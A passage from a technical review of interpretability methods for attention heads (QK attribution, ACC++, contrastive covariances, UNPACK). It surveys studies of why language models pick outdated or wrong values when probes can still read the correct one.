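Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap with QK attribution. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few interpretable features, on the residual stream at each layer. The reading position $i$ and the source position $j$ then become

$$x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n a'_n f_n + b + \varepsilon_j.$$

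Each $f$ is the direction of a feature, and $a$ or $a'$ is how strongly it is active. The constant $b$ is a bias, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Putting both sums into the formula for the attention score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \left( \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, a'_n\, f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon \right).$$

The terms add up exactly to the score. With a hundred active features on each side there are 10,000 pairs, so the researcher ranks them by size and reads the top of the list.

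In the running example, "reading" scored 2.0 and "visual" 2.4. Suppose the scores break down like this:

| Query side × key side | "reading" | "visual" | Lead of "visual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Learning style wanted" × "names a learning style" | 1.6 | 2.1 | +0.5 |
| "Latest value wanted" × "newer choice" | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Bias × "user preference" | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Terms with unexplained error | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
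| Total | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |

The largest term for "visual" is 2.1, but "reading" gets 1.6 from the same pair, so only the difference of 0.5 affects the choice. The last column explains the error. It includes a pair that favours the right word but is too weak to decide the outcome.

Each entry for a pair of features is the product of two feature strengths, which come from the head's inputs, and a weight, which belongs to the head. The 0.5 in the second row might come from a "latest value wanted" strength of 0.5, a "newer choice" strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5. If the first strength is normally 1, earlier layers produced a weak query. At full strength the pair would contribute 1.0, and "reading" would have the higher score, 2.5 to 2.4. If both strengths are normal and the weight is small, the inputs are adequate and the fault is in the head's weights.

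QK attribution can distinguish a wrong query from a faulty key matrix, which patching between two runs can't do. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the largest term in the attention score pairs the query feature "outdated" with the key feature "outdated" if the query is wrong, and the query feature "latest" with the key feature "outdated" if the head's key matrix is faulty. A researcher still needs to know which features ought to match, but no longer has to infer the head's behaviour from its output alone.

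### Head loadings

A head may read the wrong word without affecting the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge in the attribution graph. For a source feature $s$ at position $p$ and a target feature $t$ at position $r$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, \big(f_t^\top W_{OV}^{h} f_s\big)\, A^{h}_{rp}.$$

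Suppose two heads each give "visual" 0.6 of their attention, and both features have strength 1. If the term in brackets is 2.0 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, their loadings are 1.2 and 0.06, so only the first head's attention score is worth explaining.

This works because the two features are in adjacent layers. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Placing features at every layer limits each edge to one head at a time, but influences through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

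### The "correct answer" feature in multiple choice

In one test, Haiku had to say when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered B. The older graph traced the answer to the letter "B" in the list but did not show how the model chose that option.

Head loadings identified a fairly small group of heads, and QK attribution showed that they respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. Part of the attention score comes from pairing this feature with query features that are active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. Another part comes from the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context.

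Kamath and colleagues then changed the feature on the key side only, leaving the heads' matrices and the question unchanged. When they suppressed the feature on the tokens of option B and added it to those of option A or C, the model's answer changed.

This suggests a way to check why a head picked the wrong option. If Haiku answers C and the "correct answer" feature is active on "1865", the head attended to the wrong option because earlier layers activated the feature there. If the feature is active only on "1945", earlier layers identified the right option, and one has to look for another pair of features that outweighed this feature's contribution to the attention score.

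Showing that an attention head did not cause an error does not show where the error began. When Kamath and colleagues traced how the correct answer came to be marked as correct, their attribution graph led back to features representing 1945 as the end of the war and to features on the question. Unexplained error in the graph hid what other tokens had contributed.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later used *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for studying heads, to examine one of these heads on ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also worked in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers, where it matched different features for content the model had marked as relevant. These features are nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them all close together. A wrong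 option that carries another mark of relevance could therefore attract the head, and the confusion would arise in the head's key matrix.

### Removing one feature from the keys

For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the heads that copy the name respond to two features in a key, one indicating that the word is a name and the other that it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues scaled down the second feature at "Sally", but only in the attention scores of selected heads. Once they had removed it, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The word was still in the text and the heads could still have copied it, so the researchers had deliberately created a fault in the key.

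The intervention had to cover 3% to 10% of all heads. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads reduced the number needed by more than half, so self-repair is the suspected reason it was so high.

In a second experiment, the researchers created a query fault. Haiku predicts "grand" when prompted in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). When they inhibited the query-side features for "opposite", the model instead predicted synonyms such as "faible".

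More than one match between query and key features can contribute to the same attention score. When the text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", two largely independent matches lead Haiku to "Sue". The query feature "Mary" matches the key feature "token after Mary", and a query feature for names of aunts and uncles matches its counterpart in the key.

Kamath and colleagues also found heads that distinguish true statements from false ones. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The heads they call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

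The same heads responded to "18+5=23?", where query features for numbers spaced five apart matched the "5". The model showed no clear sign of having calculated the sum first. If it wrongly accepted a similar equation, someone searching for the faulty addition might be looking for a step that never happened.

### Attention that only looks wrong

Some apparent errors are a head's normal behaviour. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Haiku that reads from "Madrid" to "Messi" instead of "Modrić", although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. They tested it on 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, when one of the five is foreign. In 98% of cases, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities. The head's weights produce this reversal. The average cosine similarity between a country and its own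 cities is +0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 after the query and key matrices are applied.

In another text, the same head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on an unrelated "a". QK attribution showed that the key at "a" contained a feature for Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the feature there. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The later head was comparing two countries, although the attention map alone would have made its attention to "a" look random.

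These attributions explain single examples and may miss the general rule. For example, an early head in Haiku links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which is split into "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggest that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues varied the year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Signals in the QK matrix

Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, and their features may not be the ones that a head uses. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, took the directions from the head itself. A singular value decomposition splits the QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side:

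$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k w_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(w_k \cdot x_j).$$

In GPT-2 small, this gives 64 terms for each score. Franco and Crovella treat as noise the largest set of terms that together add nothing to the score. For example, if the terms are 9, 4, 1, −2 and −3, the last four cancel and only the 9 remains. They usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. Previous Token Head 4.11 relied mainly on one pair of directions, and S-Inhibition Head 8.6 on about six. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens.

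To find who wrote a signal, they project each earlier head's output $h$ onto the remaining directions $S$. On the query side, its contribution is

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k \cdot h,$$

and on the key side, $w_k$ takes the place of $u_k$. They keep the smallest group of heads that supplies 70% of the total, then repeat the process on each of those heads.

The trace, started from the Name Mover Heads on 256 indirect-object prompts, mostly matched the circuit found by Wang and colleagues. When only the most frequent connections were kept, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to that circuit, and the trace included 69% of the circuit's heads. Some of the disagreement may be new information, because the trace includes the components that shape the Name Mover Heads' keys, which Wang and colleagues had not tested.

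Franco and Crovella checked individual connections by removing or doubling the signal. With some exceptions, removal lowered the logit difference and doubling raised it. Interventions at the receiving head's input generally left the residual stream with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain these effects. But their traces omit the MLPs and include a head only when it puts more than half of its attention on one token.

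### ACC++ and the softmax

Franco and Crovella developed this into attention-causal communication (ACC) in 2025. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined it as ACC++. Each candidate signal is now what one earlier component writes along one of the head's directions. The method searches for the signals that would have to disappear for the head to stop attending to a chosen token.

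Because of the softmax, a signal matters only if it raises the chosen token's score relative to the others. ACC++ ranks signals with

$$\mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_s - \sum_j c_j\, p_j(t)\Big)\,dt.$$

Here $c_j$ is what the signal adds to the score of token $j$, $s$ is the chosen token, and $p(t)$ is the attention pattern when all scores are scaled by $t$. A signal that adds the same amount to every score gets a value of zero. The method removes the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recalculating the attention after each, until the weight on the chosen token falls below a threshold. With 20 tokens to choose from and the setting used for the indirect-object task, the threshold is 2.5/20 = 0.125.

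ACC++ produces much smaller graphs than ACC. For the indirect-object task, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. A language model wrote a short description of each signal from texts that activated it strongly. A test then checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. The share that passed was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

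The descriptions suggest that Name Mover Head 9.9 finds the right name in different ways depending on word order. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 matches that mark. When the indirect object comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. So the key holds useful information about the task, contrary to what Wang and colleagues supposed. The same head could therefore also fail on the two word orders for different reasons.

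Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. The stopping rule would need changing to trace an error, because ACC++ would select a signal that raises both "visual" and "reading" above the rest of the conversation. Such a signal helps explain why "visual" got so much attention, but not why it beat "reading". The trace also ends at any MLP that wrote a signal. In Gandikota and colleagues' vision-language model, where the request came from the first MLP, it would have reached the right component but not that component's inputs.

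### Contrasting matching and non-matching keys

If a researcher already suspects a particular feature, there is a more direct way to find it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries together with keys that match them on that feature and keys that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract:

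$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}].$$

Anything the two groups share cancels out in $\Delta C$, so its singular value decomposition gives the directions that carry the feature. The number of large singular values indicates how many dimensions the feature occupies. In small attention heads that the researchers trained on artificial data, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough for all its features. When the head had too few, features shared directions and the method could not separate them.

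The main test on a large model used Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and lists of nine objects, each in a labelled box. When asked which box holds the jam, the model can use the jam's place in the list or the word "jam" itself. In the heads studied, the place usually took up two or three dimensions and the word nine or ten. Swapping either the place or the word part of the keys between the right box and another box shifted some attention to the wrong box. Swapping both parts shifted most of it, while swapping random directions had almost no effect.

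Lee and colleagues can then split each score into parts due to place and word, plus an unexplained remainder. In one example, the head read the right box, but the place component also favoured box B and the word component also favoured box A. These partial mistakes were almost invisible after the softmax. In the running example, a researcher could contrast current and outdated values in the same way, then check whether the head responds to recency at all, but they would have to think of recency first.

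### Following all three inputs back to the tokens

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, extend the calculation through the whole model, including the MLPs. Their method, UNPACK, starts with each component's contribution to the answer's logit. For a head, it divides this contribution among the positions the head reads, then among the earlier components that supplied its query, keys and values. For an MLP, it assigns the contribution to the components that activated its neurons. It repeats this process until it has traced all the contributions back to the original tokens.

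The main test used 100 indirect-object prompts on GPT-2 small. When the method followed queries, keys and values, the indirect object received the most credit on 97% of prompts. When it followed only keys, this fell to 21%, or 58% excluding the start-of-text token, which receives much of the credit.

Chen and colleagues also checked the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. They measured the share of traces in which a head of the expected kind appeared among the top 100 components.

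| Input traced | Expected senders | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover queries | S-Inhibition Heads | 1 | 100% |
| S-Inhibition values | Duplicate Token Heads | 1 | 95% |
| S-Inhibition values | Induction Heads | 2 | 96% |
| Induction keys | Previous Token Heads | 3 | 98% |

In the Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the indirect object came first on every prompt.

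These results support the ranking of senders within each kind of input. They provide little evidence about whether the query or the keys matter more, because Chen and colleagues assign a third of the credit to each of the three inputs in advance. In the two-dimensional example, a query fault and a key fault would get the same split. The method is therefore more useful after another test has identified the faulty input. Contrastive covariance can provide that test for a feature chosen beforehand. UNPACK doesn't require choosing a feature, but it provides only a ranking.

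### Distance and unexplained error

Many models, including Pythia and Gemma-2, use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{ij}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where the rotation $R_{ij}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. The same pair of features can then contribute different amounts at different distances. If a pair contributes 2.0 without rotation, and the distance turns the relevant directions by 60 degrees, it contributes 2.0 × cos 60° = 1.0. "Visual" could beat "reading" because of where the two words stand, even if every feature is correct.

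Kamath and colleagues describe QK attribution without this rotation and leave open the role of position in induction. ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors before splitting the score, which gives an exact result if the query and key matrices have full rank. This also rotates the outputs of earlier heads, so the same output can appear along different directions at different positions.

Unexplained error also limits the explanation. In the table for the running example, the error terms account for only 0.1 of the 0.4 lead, so they can't have decided the outcome. If they had contributed 0.5 to the same lead, the named features alone would have favoured "reading", and the cause would lie in something the autoencoder did not capture. Such cases may be more common on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a scrambled-text request for malware, nearly everything on the scrambled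 words was unexplained error.

### When a large contribution is a cause

Within one head, a contribution has a clear causal meaning, because deleting that term from the sum and changing nothing else lowers the score by exactly that amount. The answer may still stay the same, since other heads may read the same feature or compensate for its loss. Researchers have tested these effects more thoroughly for some methods than for others. Kamath and colleagues changed features inside the attention calculation and observed the effect on the answer. Franco and colleagues found that removing ACC++ signals changed performance on the indirect-object task much more than removing random signals did. Lee and colleagues measured the effect on attention. Chen and colleagues ran knockout experiments on the scores between components, but did not measure the effect of changing a whole traced path.

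Errors of omission are harder to detect because a missing feature contributes nothing and so never appears in the ranking. Suppose earlier layers never marked "reading" as the newer choice. The attribution for the failed run would list the features that drew the head to "visual", but those features might be just as strong when the model answers correctly. Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with features that other features had suppressed, and looked for them by comparing pairs of prompts. Finding an omission still requires a second prompt on which the model succeeds, and that prompt is difficult to choose.

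## When the right answer is available but attention selects the wrong token

Outdated answers may be errors of omission, in which the signal that one value has replaced another is missing or too weak. Guo and colleagues, whose September 2026 study supplied the running example, found that a simple classifier could usually read the current value from an open-weight model's activations even when the model gave an old one. They concluded that the models retain the current value but fail to select it because attention favours the old values.

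### Outdated answers in Qwen2.5-7B

In each of 1,200 generated dialogues, a user changes a preference one to six times, and the model must then give the current value. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value in 471 dialogues, an old value of the same preference in 589, and a value of a different preference in 76.

Some of the 589 answers may be defensible. In half the dialogues, the user says late in the conversation that they are still thinking about an old value, which could mean they have gone back to it. Qwen gave an old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of these dialogues, depending on how close the other preferences were to the question. When the researchers marked the late mention as historical, the share fell to 25.5%.

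Guo and colleagues then trained a probe, a classifier that predicts one piece of information from a model's activations. It used the final-layer vector at the last token to assign a probability to each of the 21 values in the dataset. On dialogues where Qwen gave an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it 3.2% to 6.4%. Guessing among the values each dialogue gives for the preference would assign it about 29%, so the probe did more than detect which values appeared. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 82.2%.

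In Qwen, old values also received a larger share of the attention on the preference's values when the model failed than when it answered correctly. The difference was 19.4 percentage points after adjusting for prompt length. In Llama it was only 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.8. Llama makes the same mistakes and its current values are about as readable, so the explanation for Qwen may not apply to it. But the measure averages over all heads and could miss a shift in a few important ones.

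A clear shift in attention towards old values does not always lead to an error. In a separate comparison of five models, conflicting updates moved attention towards old values even when the models answered correctly.

### What the renamed prompts can test

For the causal tests, Guo and colleagues used simpler prompts made of lines that assign values to variables. They took 120 prompts on which Qwen failed and renamed the variable in the earlier lines to create counterparts on which it succeeded. For example, a prompt might set "mode" to red, then blue, then green, and ask for the current mode. Its counterpart might set "lamp" to red, "door" to blue and "mode" to green, so that red and blue no longer compete with green.

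The researchers restored one kind of component at a time in the failed run:

| Component restored | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Keys of all assignments | 11.1% |
| Query at the last token | 11.2% |
| Late MLP outputs | 13.2% |
| Residual stream, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream, late layers | 78.1% |

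Among the queries and keys, the old assignments' keys clearly matter most, but they need not be faulty. In the failed run, the key at "red" may correctly encode an assignment to "mode". The causal mask prevents it from encoding that a later line replaces this value. Restoring the key from the counterpart inserts a key for an assignment to "lamp", even though the failed prompt assigns "red" to "mode". The answer improves because the old assignment no longer competes for attention, which could happen even if every original key was as accurate as it could be.

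The failed run may lack a signal marking the last assignment as the most recent, or a query that matches such a signal. The comparison prompt cannot reliably supply either, because it contains only one assignment to "mode" and the model can find the answer without any information about order. The result therefore depends on the choice of comparison prompt.

It may also explain the negative recovery for the current assignment's key, though this is untested. In the failed run, that key could contain some sign that the line updates an earlier value. The counterpart's key would lack this sign because the counterpart has no earlier value to update.

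Qwen seems to have some information about order. With eight old values and one current value, it answered correctly in 38% to 51% of cases, depending on prompt length. A model that ignored order would choose the latest of nine randomly ordered assignments only one time in nine. When Qwen gave an old value, it chose the most recent of the eight 43.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a uniform choice.

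With rotary position encoding, attention cannot reliably use distance from the question to pick the current value over an old one. Guo and colleagues give a simplified example with a single rotation that repeats every ten tokens. A current value one token from the question gets about six times as much attention as an old value five tokens away. If both move five tokens further back, the old value gets about six times as much attention as the current one.

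A real but small preference for the latest value may also be insufficient when there are many old ones. Suppose the current value scores 1 higher than each of four old values. Its share of their combined attention is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 4e^0} \approx 0.40.$$

In the one-layer model that Guo and colleagues analyse, the probability of outputting a value equals its attention weight, so this head would usually lead to an old answer. In their experiments, however, Qwen always gave its most likely answer. Each old value in this example has a weight of only 0.15, so their combined weight does not explain why one of them would be more likely than the current value.

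### Following a key upstream in Pythia-160M

Pythia-160M has only 144 heads, so the researchers could test them all. When each prompt contained four old values, the model answered 466 of 648 prompts correctly and gave an old value for 142. The researchers ranked the heads on 43 matched pairs of prompts and tested the ranking on 53 others. Replacing twelve heads produced 81% of the change produced by replacing all of them. The two largest contributions were 0.36 from L8H10 (head 10 in layer 8) and 0.19 from L8H2.

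For both heads, Guo and colleagues measured the attention scores and the copied content separately. The QK margin is the current assignment's attention score minus the highest score among the old assignments. The OV margin measures how strongly the current assignment's value vector favours its own token over the best alternative, before attention weighting.

| Head and measure | Correct answers | Old-value answers |
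|---|---|---|
| L8H10, QK margin | 1.70 | −0.26 |
| L8H10, attention to the current value | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| L8H10, OV margin | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| L8H2, QK margin | 1.86 | −6.31 |
| L8H2, attention to the current value | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| L8H2, OV margin | 0.20 | 0.18 |

On errors, the QK margins favor other tokens over the current value, while the OV margins barely change. Both heads would still promote the current value if they attended to it, so the error comes from the match between query and key.

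Restoring queries and keys separately identified the keys as the main cause in L8H2. Recovery from the query was lower than recovery from the keys by 1.00 to 1.62 times the full gap between failed and successful runs. For L8H10, the head that contributes most to the answer, the interval for the same difference ran from −2.40 to 4.53, so either the queries or the keys could be the main cause.

The researchers then traced L8H2's key to eleven heads and one MLP in layers 3 to 7. Replacing these inputs produced the 0.75 recovery mentioned earlier, compared with an average of 0.06 for random inputs. It also restored 0.86 of the gap in the attention score, compared with 0.04. This is good evidence that the selected components affect the match.

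The 0.75 is surprisingly high for a change to one head's key, given that L8H2 contributed only 0.19 when the researchers replaced whole heads. The two figures have different baselines, and a new key combined with the old query can have an unusually large effect. The replaced inputs might also have influenced other heads, and if so, the 0.75 would overstate L8H2's importance.

The twelve components carry something that differs between the successful and failed prompts, which could be the variable's name, the order of assignments, or both. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the components encode the order. Testing this would require changing the order while keeping the name fixed, then checking whether the same inputs change the key. Until then, the trace shows which components influence L8H2's key, but not which of them failed.

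### A repair that later messages undo

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues tested when Pythia-160M starts to favour the old value. They cut each conversation short at several points and appended the same question each time. In 39 of 121 failures, the model already favoured the old value right after the update. In the other 82, it did so only after later text.

Copying the current assignment's key from a matching conversation that the model answered correctly prevented 93% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update. It prevented only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question. Copying the query prevented 77% and 6%, respectively.

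The causal mask keeps later messages from changing the repaired key, but they can add competing keys and change the final query. Suppose the old value scores 3, and the repair raises the current value's score from 2 to 4. The current value then gets 0.73 of the attention split between the two. If a later mention of the old value scores 5, the current value's share falls to 0.24, although its score is still 4.

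The current value also becomes harder to read as the conversation continues. The probe gave it an average probability of 0.81 right after the update and 0.35 at the final question, compared with at most about 0.22 for probes with randomised labels. Some of the readable information disappears, so it is only partly right to say that Pythia keeps the current value but does not select it.

Restoring the current assignment's key made Qwen's answer worse, whereas here it prevented most immediate errors. The models and prompts differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but they also don't support a single explanation of what is wrong with that key.

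Guo and colleagues later adjusted attention directly at the end of the prompt. They used a parser to identify the current and old values, then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones in selected heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected 395 of the 467 answers that gave an old value and preserved all 400 correct answers. Llama is the model in which average attention did not clearly differ between failed and correct answers, so redirecting attention can fix an error even when there is little evidence that a shift in attention caused it.

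### Looking for a mark of the current value

If these errors occur because nothing marks which value is newer, a probe might have trouble telling which value is current. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested this in eight models on dialogues in which a model must turn a user's requests into a database query. When the user changed a value, probes at each value's own mention identified the old value in 86.8% to 89.8% of cases and the new value in 88.5% to 94.1%. At the position just before the model acts, a probe choosing which of the two was current scored between 47.7% and 57.6%, where chance is 50%.

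The models may still have the information. On a second set of dialogues, the probe again performed near chance, but three of the larger models chose the current value in 76% to 82% of the cases the probe got wrong. These models may represent the choice in a form the probe cannot read, or make the choice only while writing the query.

The probe in Guo and colleagues' dialogues did much better at the last token, probably because the final question had already named the preference. The models that Dokme and Heck studied had not yet selected which query field to fill in. When the researchers supplied the field name, the accuracy of a probe for exact values rose from 18.2–31.3% to 61.8–94.2%.

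Dokme and Heck also blocked later tokens from attending to a value's original mention. This lowered the value's log-probability relative to the competing value by an average of 14.66 if the value was still current and 6.31 if a later message had replaced it. The models were therefore still influenced by a replaced value, but less than by a current one. Four turns after an update, four of the eight models depended more on the original mention of the old value than on that of the new one.

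Perhaps the model never stores an updated state before the question arrives. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that CodeLlama-13B combines changes to a box's contents in parallel at the last token, rather than processing them one after another. If models handle preferences the same way, the model may never mark "reading" as the current choice, and the failure would begin when it compares the updates at the end.

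There is also evidence against a simple account based on identity and recency. Guo and colleagues fitted one linear score for whether a value belonged to the right preference and another for how recent it was. The two scores combined predicted Qwen's answer on 43.0% of held-out examples, compared with 79.2% for the identity score alone. The recency score may have been a poor measure, but the result does not support the idea that identity and recency add up to the model's choice.

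### Choosing the wrong candidate or none at all

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, study a broader kind of failure called procedural hallucination, in which the prompt fully determines the answer but the model reports something else. In one task, KEY1 has the value "apple" and KEY2 the value "banana", with filler text after each, and the model must report KEY1's value. In the other, a single key gets three values in turn, and the model must report the first. Here a preference for recent values causes the error, so marking recency would help only if the query used the mark correctly.

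They distinguish two ways to fail, using a set $C$ of about 50 candidate answers. With $z(x)$ for the logit of token $x$ and $v^*$ for the right answer,

$$\mathrm{GateGap} = \max_{v \in C} z(v) - \max_{x \notin C} z(x), \qquad \mathrm{ValueGap} = z(v^*) - \max_{v \in C,\, v \ne v^*} z(v).$$

A negative gate gap means the model's top-ranked token is not one of the candidates; it may be a punctuation mark, for example. If the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative, the model chooses the wrong candidate. Reading the wrong key would naturally lead to a wrong candidate, but a non-candidate token may have little to do with which value the model selected.

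Karim and colleagues report that most errors in difficult conditions are wrong candidates. For Qwen2.5-3B, however, the split depends heavily on the filler. The table shows the two-key task:

| Filler | Filler tokens | Accuracy | Errors outside the candidates | Errors with a wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes 12 copies of the wrong value | 256 | 10.7% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Includes 12 copies of the wrong value | 1,024 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 96.8% |
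| One token repeated | 256 | 2.6% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| One token repeated | 1,024 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Wrong candidates dominate when the filler keeps repeating one. With a single repeated token as filler, the model mostly fails to give a candidate.

On wrong-candidate errors with 256 filler tokens, a final-layer probe identified the right value 73.9% of the time. Guessing between the two values assigned in the prompt would already give 50%, though the researchers compare the result with a chance level of 2% for 50 candidates. The filler also repeats the wrong value, so the probe could identify the other one without connecting it to KEY1. With 512 filler tokens, accuracy fell to 39.0%. On the three-value task, where guessing among the assigned values would give 33%, accuracy was 35.4% with 256 filler tokens and 12.4% with 512. These results are much weaker evidence of a readable answer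 than the comparison with 2% suggests.

Karim and colleagues also patched late-layer outputs from successful runs with random filler into failed runs. Patching in attention outputs often helped, with recovery as high as 0.36 in Gemma-2-2b-it. Patching in the last layer's MLP output gave a recovery of −0.20 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and −0.19 in Gemma. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that late MLPs corrupt the answer, because a negative recovery means that the successful run's MLP output helped the right answer less than the failed run's own output did. The MLPs may push against the right answer in both runs, but no more strongly in the failed one.

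Karim and colleagues' repair restates the right assignment every 128 tokens. For Qwen2.5-3B with 1,024 filler tokens, it raised correct answers on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400. So the model can copy the value when the prompt repeats it nearby. But the repair adds new places to read from, so its success does not show why the model failed to use the original one. Restating the wrong value, or an irrelevant one in the same format, would show how much of the gain comes from the content. They define both controls but report no results for them.

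The repair failed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the three-value task with 2,048 filler tokens, raising accuracy only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer giving a candidate answer. But the average value gap was still −1.35 after the repair, so the model usually also favored a wrong candidate over the correct one.

### Legible failures in sixteen models

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) use a stricter design in *Legible Failures*, their term for errors in which a probe can still recover the right answer. Each prompt pairs eight entities with eight tasks, adds 64 random tokens and asks for one entity's task. Their baseline is 12.5%, the accuracy of guessing among the tasks in the prompt. They chose the probe's layer on one set of prompts and tested it on another.

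The experiment covered 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, two of which made too few errors to analyse. On the errors of the other 14, the probe's accuracy exceeded the baseline by an average of 19.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 29.6. The best result was 65%, in OPT-1.3B, but the median was 29%, so in a typical model the probe did not recover the right answer for most errors.

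To rule out that the probe was just detecting recent or frequent words, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list of pairs fixed and changed only the entity in the question. The probe's answer changed to match the new question, and its accuracy averaged 37.1 points above the baseline. This shows that the probe detects a connection between the entity and its task, which the two-key experiment did not establish.

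The result does not clearly extend to outdated answers. When a later instruction replaced an entity's task, the probe's accuracy on errors in Pythia-1.4B was 30.7%, which Ravulapalli and colleagues describe as near the baseline. Guo and colleagues found replaced preferences much easier to handle, with the current value at 84.8% in Qwen. The two studies used different models, tasks and probes, so it is unclear how general either result is.

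Ravulapalli and colleagues then used the probe to change the model's answer. Let $\mu_e$ be the average activation for the answer the model gave and $\mu_p$ the average for the answer the probe chose. At one layer, they changed the activation $h$ at the last token to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\mu_p - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_p - \mu_e \rVert}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by an average of 16.8 points. The change happens only when the probe and the model disagree, and it does not require knowing the right answer. The table shows the share of errors that different directions repaired in the most and the least responsive of the models with many errors:

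| Model | Probe's answer | Random direction | Known right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10% | 2% | 18% |

The low result for the known right answer in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B suggests that the intervention itself has little effect there, regardless of what the probe can read. In Pythia-1.4B, the information the probe reads is enough to change most wrong answers when the experimenters add it back in a strong form. But they add it after earlier attention heads have run, so the repair does not show whether any of those heads read the wrong token.

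*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a follow-up, separates the two parts of this intervention, which are choosing an answer and steering the model towards it. At an early stage of Pythia-1.4B's training, steering towards the known right answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while steering towards the probe's choice repaired only 56. At the end of training, steering towards the right answer repaired 241 of 271 errors, and steering towards the probe's choice repaired 174. The model therefore already responded strongly to steering early in training, when the probe's choices were much less useful than they were at the end.

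### Why a readable answer may go unused

Ravulapalli and Chadha also explain why a probe's success on errors is weak evidence that the model discarded information. Suppose A and B are each right half the time, and the model's final activation always encodes which one is right. The logit for A is always 0, and the logit for B is −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model therefore always answers A, and it errs whenever B is right. A probe on the activation identifies the right answer in all of these cases, but so would a classifier that used only the logit for B, because the logits still contain the information.

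In general, let $Z$ be the right answer, $R$ the final activation, $S$ the candidates' logits and $\hat{Z}$ the model's answer. The remaining uncertainty about $Z$, written as the entropy $H$, can only grow at each step:

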